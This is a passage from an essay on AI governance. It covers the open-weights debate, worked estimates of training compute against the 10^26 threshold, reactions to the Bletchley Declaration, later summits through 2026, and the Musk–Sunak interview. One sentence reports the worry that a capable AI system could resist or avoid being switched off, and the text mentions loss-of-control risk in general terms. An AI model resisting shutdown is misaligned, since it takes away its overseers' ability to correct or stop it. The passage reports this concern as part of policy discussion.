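The British government did not take up the idea. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, backed open source during the summit and said any restriction should have to pass a "high bar". Kanjun Qiu, who runs the AI company Imbue and took part in the roundtables, said the two camps were closer there than they looked on X. Qiu reported that one side thought current models were safe and researchers should be free to study them, while the other feared that today's models could give bad actors a head start. They disagreed about the threshold at which a developer should stop releasing weights. For general-purpose models, the executive order had set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations.

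### Working through the compute threshold

A rule of thumb gives the computation needed to train a language model: 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations while the model makes its prediction, and about four more while the training software works out how to correct it. The largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, so:

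6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about 120 times below the threshold. Soumith Chintala, a Meta engineer, gave a figure of about 5 × 10^24 for such a model in a post on X. His number does not fit the rule, but even if it were right, the model would have been 20 times too small to report. The same rule gives these results for two later open-weight models, using the sizes their developers published:

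| Model | Release | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Computation | Distance below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | about 120 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | about 2.6 times |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | about 30 times |

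Ng objected that a fixed threshold would eventually apply to small companies with no compliance department, because "Today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch". A rough calculation shows how long that might take. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip in 2023, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a run of 10^26 operations takes around 70 million chip-hours, or $140 million at $2 an hour. If the price of computation halved every two years, the same run would cost about $4 million after a decade.

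Ng was right that the rule would eventually have reached small firms, but that would have taken years, and the order let the Secretary of Commerce revise the threshold. There was also an argument for lowering it, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of computation. A model that stays under the threshold in 2030 may therefore be more dangerous than one that crossed it in 2025.

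DeepSeek-V3 illustrates the problem. Its Chinese developer, DeepSeek, reported that the model performed about as well as leading closed models, although training it took less than a tenth of the computation used for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only a small share of them for each token. Narayanan and colleagues had doubted in 2023 that any criterion fixed in advance could predict how risky a particular model would be. They also noticed that once a developer releases an open model, other people can cheaply retrain it to behave very differently without having to report it under the rule.

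Hammond had cited a forecast that no model might cross the threshold of 10^26 operations until after 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI used more than that to train Grok 3, which it released in February 2025. Trump had already revoked the order by then, so the rule that provoked so much anger on X never applied to that release. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold but adds a revenue test, which largely addresses Ng's objection.

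### The dispute up to late 2026

The order had also told the Commerce Department to consult the public about open weights. In July 2024 the White House decided to leave them alone "for now at least", O'Brien (2024) reported in *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI*. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that wrote the recommendations, wanted the government to do its own research and build the expertise to spot emerging risks. Under Biden, the order's reporting rules never grew into the ban some had expected. Official policy moved further towards open models under Trump. Casado and colleagues noted that his AI Action Plan put open source at its centre, and they gave China's rapid progress as one reason for the change.

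China's progress then led to a new threat to openness. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and only months behind the best closed ones. That summer, policymakers in Washington were debating whether to limit Americans' access to Chinese models such as Kimi K3, and on 24 July, 25 companies and organisations replied with an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Andreessen Horowitz, which had all supported open release in 2023. Fortune (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wanted the world to have "both frontier closed models and frontier open models".

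Much of the letter repeats Mozilla's case from 2023, but its signatories conceded more to critics of open release. They wrote that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that a developer loses control of a model on release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They answered that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to find and repair weaknesses first. In place of LeCun's concern about cultural diversity, they wrote about American "sovereignty" and customers' freedom from any single supplier. The signatories also had commercial reasons to support open models. Nvidia and Dell sell hardware for running them, and Michele Catasta of Replit told Fortune (2026) that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" on what companies pay for AI.

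OpenAI, which LeCun had accused of wanting open models regulated out of existence, also signed the letter. Its name appeared on a longer list of signatories when Microsoft (2026) posted the letter on its own site. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) put the total at 235 companies by early August.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. In a response three days later, it said it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", but Amodei warned of cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments with models more powerful than American ones. He also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. The signatories defended distillation as a normal technique and wanted narrower legal remedies for unlawful copying. A limit on distillation would still let companies publish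 weights, but it could slow the open developers who rely on distillation to keep up.

Ng still opposes restrictions on open models. Mythos, the Anthropic model that persuaded him there was a real risk to software, is closed, so Anthropic can decide who uses it and withdraw access. Open models are only months behind, so defenders have about that long to fix the flaws a model like Mythos finds before anyone can download one with similar abilities. The developer of an open model can give defenders more time only by holding back the weights.

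## How the Declaration and the Musk–Sunak conversation were received

On 1 November the governments at Bletchley Park agreed a joint declaration that did not address the dispute over open models. They did not mention licences, compute thresholds or the release of model weights, and they asked countries to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. Readers on X and in the press argued instead about whether the declaration had any substance and which dangers it prioritised.

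### What the signatories agreed

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, including the United States, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) gives the full text. The signatories saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They named misuse and loss of control, the two concerns on the summit's agenda, as causes. They were most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology, and frontier AI making disinformation worse.

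Their promises were much weaker than their description of the danger. They resolved to:

- identify shared risks and build a common scientific understanding of them;
- develop policies based on those risks, which could differ from country to country;
- support an international network of research on frontier AI safety;
- meet again in 2024.

The Declaration also says that companies developing frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, and encourages them to be open about how they would measure and limit dangerous abilities. These statements placed no legal duty on anyone. The Declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "existential".

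The next day's agreement on testing was more concrete, but fewer governments joined it, and China did not. The Irish Times' *AI will render all jobs obsolete, Elon Musk tells AI safety summit* (2023) described it as voluntary and named OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Amazon, Mistral, Microsoft and Meta as participants. Neither the summit nor Biden's executive order required government approval before a product's release, but Felipe Thomaz, a marketing professor quoted in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes*, said that together they did, and called this a triumph of lobbying by the largest AI companies. Such a requirement would have been close to the outcome LeCun had predicted.

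### Praise for a shared admission of risk

Matt Clifford, Sunak's summit representative, posted on X that it was a "huge moment" to have the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and China's vice minister of science, Wu Zhaohui, both speaking about AI safety at the summit. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, wrote that it used to be controversial to say AI's capabilities might be outrunning its safety, and that the signatories had now agreed that AI "poses significant risks".

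In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, found it "tremendously heartening" that countries as different as Kenya, the United States and China had agreed on priorities. He was more concerned about what came next than about the strength of the declaration's language. Companies' safety policies still lacked key details, and researchers did not yet know how to guarantee the safety of a system that could take many kinds of action in an open-ended setting.

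China's agreement was less novel than some supporters thought. *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, pointed out that all 193 members of UNESCO had adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021. But that recommendation came a year before ChatGPT's release and covered AI ethics in general. At Bletchley, China and the United States endorsed a specific concern about losing control of the most advanced models.

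For some governments, agreeing to the Declaration was a real change of position. Australian AI safety campaigners noted that their industry minister, Ed Husic, had written a newspaper article in June dismissing concerns about catastrophic risk. Five months later he represented Australia at the summit, and the country agreed to the Declaration.

### "Catastrophic" without "existential"

People who feared that AI could cause human extinction were both pleased and frustrated. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose widely read AI newsletter warns that the technology could kill everyone, complained that the governments had softened the language on the most important issues. He wrote that "catastrophic" was not as good as "existential" or "extinction" but would have to do. He also said that six months earlier he would have been thrilled to hear that governments would get this far. Control AI, a campaign group,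 criticized the omission of the stronger words more harshly. PauseAI, another campaign group, welcomed the testing agreement but said governments would eventually need rules that applied before training began.

Whether the risk is described as catastrophe or extinction affects what policy follows. People can recover from most catastrophes and write better rules afterwards, as they have after air crashes and chemical leaks. The main argument for restricting a technology before anyone has proved it dangerous is that nobody could do this after extinction. A government that accepts only the risk of catastrophe can reasonably decide to study the technology first, which is more or less what the signatories did.

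Mowshowitz suspected that Sunak had avoided the word "existential" to keep the consensus together. Sunak had spoken openly of existential risk before the summit but did not mention it in his closing speech. When a reporter asked when people should start losing sleep over it, he said they shouldn't, because experts disagreed about the risk. He still thought governments should act despite the uncertainty. Several Chinese scientists, at least, did not object to the word, since they had just signed the joint statement with Western colleagues that used it.

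### Present and future harms

Other critics thought the summit had focused on the wrong dangers. Most of their best-known attacks, including Whittaker's, Gomez's and the civil society letter, came before the Declaration and targeted the summit's agenda. Cantwell-Corn published comments from the organisers alongside the letter. Kate Bell of the Trades Union Congress said that AI was already helping to decide who gets hired and fired, and that it "shouldn't just be tech bros and politicians" who shape its future. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group said British government bodies were already using automated systems that exposed citizens to error and bias "on a massive scale".

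Inside the summit, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, told ministers and executives that they risked "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors" (Kak, 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*). She and LeCun feared the same few companies, but she blamed the accumulation of data, computing power, talent and capital, while he blamed regulation.

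There was criticism from the right as well. In *The AI Safety Summit was undermined by sci-fi catastrophism*, an article for the website ConservativeHome, Kuszynski (2023) called the focus on existential risk "a waste of time". Kamala Harris, the US vice-president, put the objection more diplomatically in a speech at the American embassy in London, asking whether it was not "existential" for an elderly man when a faulty algorithm threw him off his healthcare plan. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, the Washington think tank CSIS considered this the most contentious issue of the summit.

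Two critics argued that a focus on frontier AI could keep governments from dealing with present harms. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute said that researchers had spent a decade developing remedies for the known harms of AI, and that governments were using frontier AI as an excuse for not applying them. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, wrote in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that governments had once prepared for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came, while paying too little attention to the ordinary software flaws that let criminals steal data on an industrial scale. Because effort is limited, work on an exaggerated threat can leave less for a real one.

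Martin's example is a good warning about hype, but it does not show that the warnings about AI were exaggerated too. It also matters whether work on near-term risks competes with work on catastrophic ones. Kanjun Qiu, the Imbue chief executive, reported on X that an early speaker at the summit had called the choice between them a "false debate". Qiu agreed, because better defences for water supplies and computer networks would help against both. That is right about cyberattacks but less convincing about a biased loan decision, where the victim needs a regulator willing to enforce discrimination law and testing a laboratory's newest model will not help.

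Defenders of the Declaration could reply that it did cover present harms. In *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it’s a solid start*, Meyer (2023) pointed to a passage that lists human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and data protection among the issues governments need to address. The signatories also mentioned deceptive content and called all these issues "critically important". John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, thought the signatories had stretched "safety" to cover "pretty much all values under the sun", and hoped this meant they had quietly given up the narrower focus on extinction.

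Hogarth's staff had also addressed the subject at the summit, where their demonstrations covered harms to society as well as misuse and loss of control. According to Qiu, delegates heard about a model that suggested "diplomat" as a career to affluent people 90% of the time and "historian" to poor people 75% of the time.

But the signatories dealt with bias and privacy mainly by welcoming the work of other international bodies. Their own agenda, at the end of the text, covers only frontier AI. The passage Meyer cited disproves the charge that they denied present harms, but it gave Bell and Burke no new protection.

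### What came of it

The Lowy Institute dismissed the Declaration as a "jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes" but thought the testing agreement might have more substance. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, said that "agreeing that AI is risky is no progress". Both had a point about the text, but the summit also produced institutions that continued after it ended.

Britain's AI Safety Institute, which grew out of Hogarth's taskforce, was to test new models for dangerous abilities. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and LeCun all welcomed it. LeCun posted that AI safety was "in dire need of reliable data" and that the institute might supply some to a field "rife with wild speculations". Hogarth replied that they had talked the day before and agreed on many things. The institute was one of the few things in the argument that both LeCun and the people he accused wanted, perhaps because each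 side expected the data to prove it right.

The institute did gain access to unreleased models. In late 2024, working with its new American counterpart, it tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before their release. In February 2025 Keir Starmer's Labour government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The civil society groups had feared a change of this kind, and the Declaration's signatories had called bias mitigation critically important fifteen months earlier.

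Bengio's scientific report also continued after the government that commissioned it left office. His team published an interim version in May 2024, a full report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, had hoped it would do for AI what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate science, but more quickly.

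The political agreement proved more fragile. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. France then named its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to investment. JD Vance, the US vice-president, said there that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement, though China signed. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and contained too little on national security. India hosted the next gathering in February 2026 as the AI Impact Summit. Gill had judged Bletchley a success in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, written for the Institute for Government a week after the summit, but warned that British influence over AI might already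 have peaked.

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, made another attempt at international agreement on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) set out his call for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that Burnham wanted international principles before a dedicated British law.

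The summit's supporters can point out that a British prime minister now treats loss of control over AI as a matter for the world's largest economies, which many people would have found eccentric before Bletchley. Critics can reply that Burnham is still asking for the oversight and independent checks that the Declaration's signatories only encouraged. Three years of summits had not made these an international obligation.

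### The conversation at Lancaster House

After closing the summit on 2 November, Sunak returned to London to interview Musk at Lancaster House, a government mansion. *Sunak branded ‘out of touch’ for saying people should give up pay* (Wingate, 2023) gave the length as 50 minutes, while The Irish Times gave it as 40. Only an invited audience of business leaders saw the interview live, and X streamed a recording later, though some captions and reports called it a live event.

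Earlier that day, Musk had made fun of the summit by posting a cartoon on X in which Britain, the United States, Europe and China each spoke of AI's danger to humanity while secretly hoping to develop it first. He captioned it "Sigh". The Irish Times placed the post several hours before the summit, but Henshall (2023), in *Elon Musk Tells Rishi Sunak AI Will Eliminate the Need for Jobs*, placed it hours before the interview and linked to it. Henshall was right. The post's identification number encodes the time it was posted, about 4 p.m. on 2 November.

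The cartoon's joke also applied to Musk, who had launched xAI four months after signing the March letter. Critics suggested he had wanted the pause so he could catch up with OpenAI.

In person, Musk was friendlier and predicted that the summit would "go down in history as being very important". He called AI "the most disruptive force in history" and said a point would come "where no job is needed", though people could still work for their own satisfaction. He expected an "age of abundance" with a "universal high income", and wondered how people would find meaning when a "magic genie" could do everything for them. Sunak was uneasy about this and replied that he believed "work gives you meaning", but he did not press Musk on who would pay for the high income.

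Musk's comments on regulation were closer to the argument on X. *Elon Musk says AI regulation 'will be annoying'* (Seal, 2023) quoted him saying that "having a referee is a good thing". Euronews' *Musk and Sunak discuss 'disruptive force' of AI at UK summit* (2023) reported that he saw a role for governments "when the public safety is at risk". He told Sunak that he disagreed with less than 1% of regulations. The New Statesman found this hard to reconcile with his post from the previous month, which said regulations were slowly strangling civilisation.

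Sunak said that AI companies should not "mark their own homework", but he also thought it too early for Britain to legislate. His new institute could test a model only with the developer's cooperation and could not block its release, so it lacked a referee's power to penalise players.

Musk also wanted physical safeguards. He said a humanoid robot "can basically chase you anywhere" and a software update might one day make it unfriendly, so people needed an off switch that would put it in a safe state. An off switch works for a robot that someone can reach, but does little about the danger Hinton and Bengio described, of a system capable enough to resist or avoid being turned off.

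Sunak and Musk agreed on inviting China. Sunak said the decision had not been easy, and his predecessor Liz Truss had written to him that she was "deeply disturbed" by it. Musk thought a summit without China would have been "pointless", because a country outside any agreement "would just jump into the lead and exceed us all". That fear was behind his cartoon, and it explains why he mocked the governments for racing but still wanted them to sign something together.

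### A prime minister on Musk's platform

People objected to the Musk–Sunak conversation before it took place. Sunak announced the event with a video on X in which the "10" on the door of Downing Street turned into the X logo. Tania Duarte, who runs a non-profit that promotes public understanding of AI, told PoliticsHome she had taken it for a joke. "We're giving up the seat of democracy and giving it to a private firm," she said in the site's *AI Experts Find Rishi Sunak And Elon Musk Interview "Depressing"*. PoliticsHome also published a Savanta poll in which 55% of the British public thought large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy.

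The arrangements gave critics further grounds for complaint. The New Statesman's correspondent, who was in the room, reported that X had exclusive broadcast rights and that organisers told television channels to use its footage. They seated journalists at the back and did not let them ask questions. Ed Vaizey, a Conservative peer and former culture secretary, called Musk's inclusion a "pathetic gimmick". Véliz thought the interview was "a mistake", arguing that executives with a financial interest in AI should be less prominent in discussions of how to regulate it. Even Martin, who defended the summit at length, called the decision to hold the interview "silly".

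Sunak defended the conversation by pointing to Musk's knowledge of AI. He told the BBC that Musk had developed and invested in AI and had warned of its risks for more than a decade, and that governments would have to work with the companies building it. An unnamed Conservative MP said the only thing worse than talking to Musk was not talking to him. A Labour shadow minister agreed that the government had to engage with him, but called a question-and-answer session that promoted his platform "sycophantic and desperate".

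Sunak's defence justified meeting Musk but not the terms of the meeting, a weakness the shadow minister had identified. Sunak could have heard the same views in a room where reporters asked questions and any broadcaster could film. He did ask about content moderation on X, where many people blamed Musk for spreading misinformation. Musk answered that whoever appoints the censors controls the information, and praised a system in which users correct one another's posts. Sunak called it "the wisdom of the crowds", where a journalist might have asked about the moderators Musk had fired.

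Gill was more balanced. He accepted that Sunak had achieved his narrow aims at the summit, but found the conversation "oddly deferential" and doubted that Downing Street had needed to concede so much to Musk to get it.

The complaint reached the House of Commons on 22 November, as Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2023) records. Daniel Zeichner, the Labour MP for Cambridge, said the world had "cringed" at Sunak's "fawning welcome" and that advertisers were now fleeing X after Musk's latest outburst. According to The Independent's *Sunak defends Elon Musk interview after MP says ‘world cringed’*, Sunak replied that he found it "extraordinary" that Zeichner did not understand how much technology companies mattered to economic growth, and said the world had seen Britain take a lead in defining the rules for AI.
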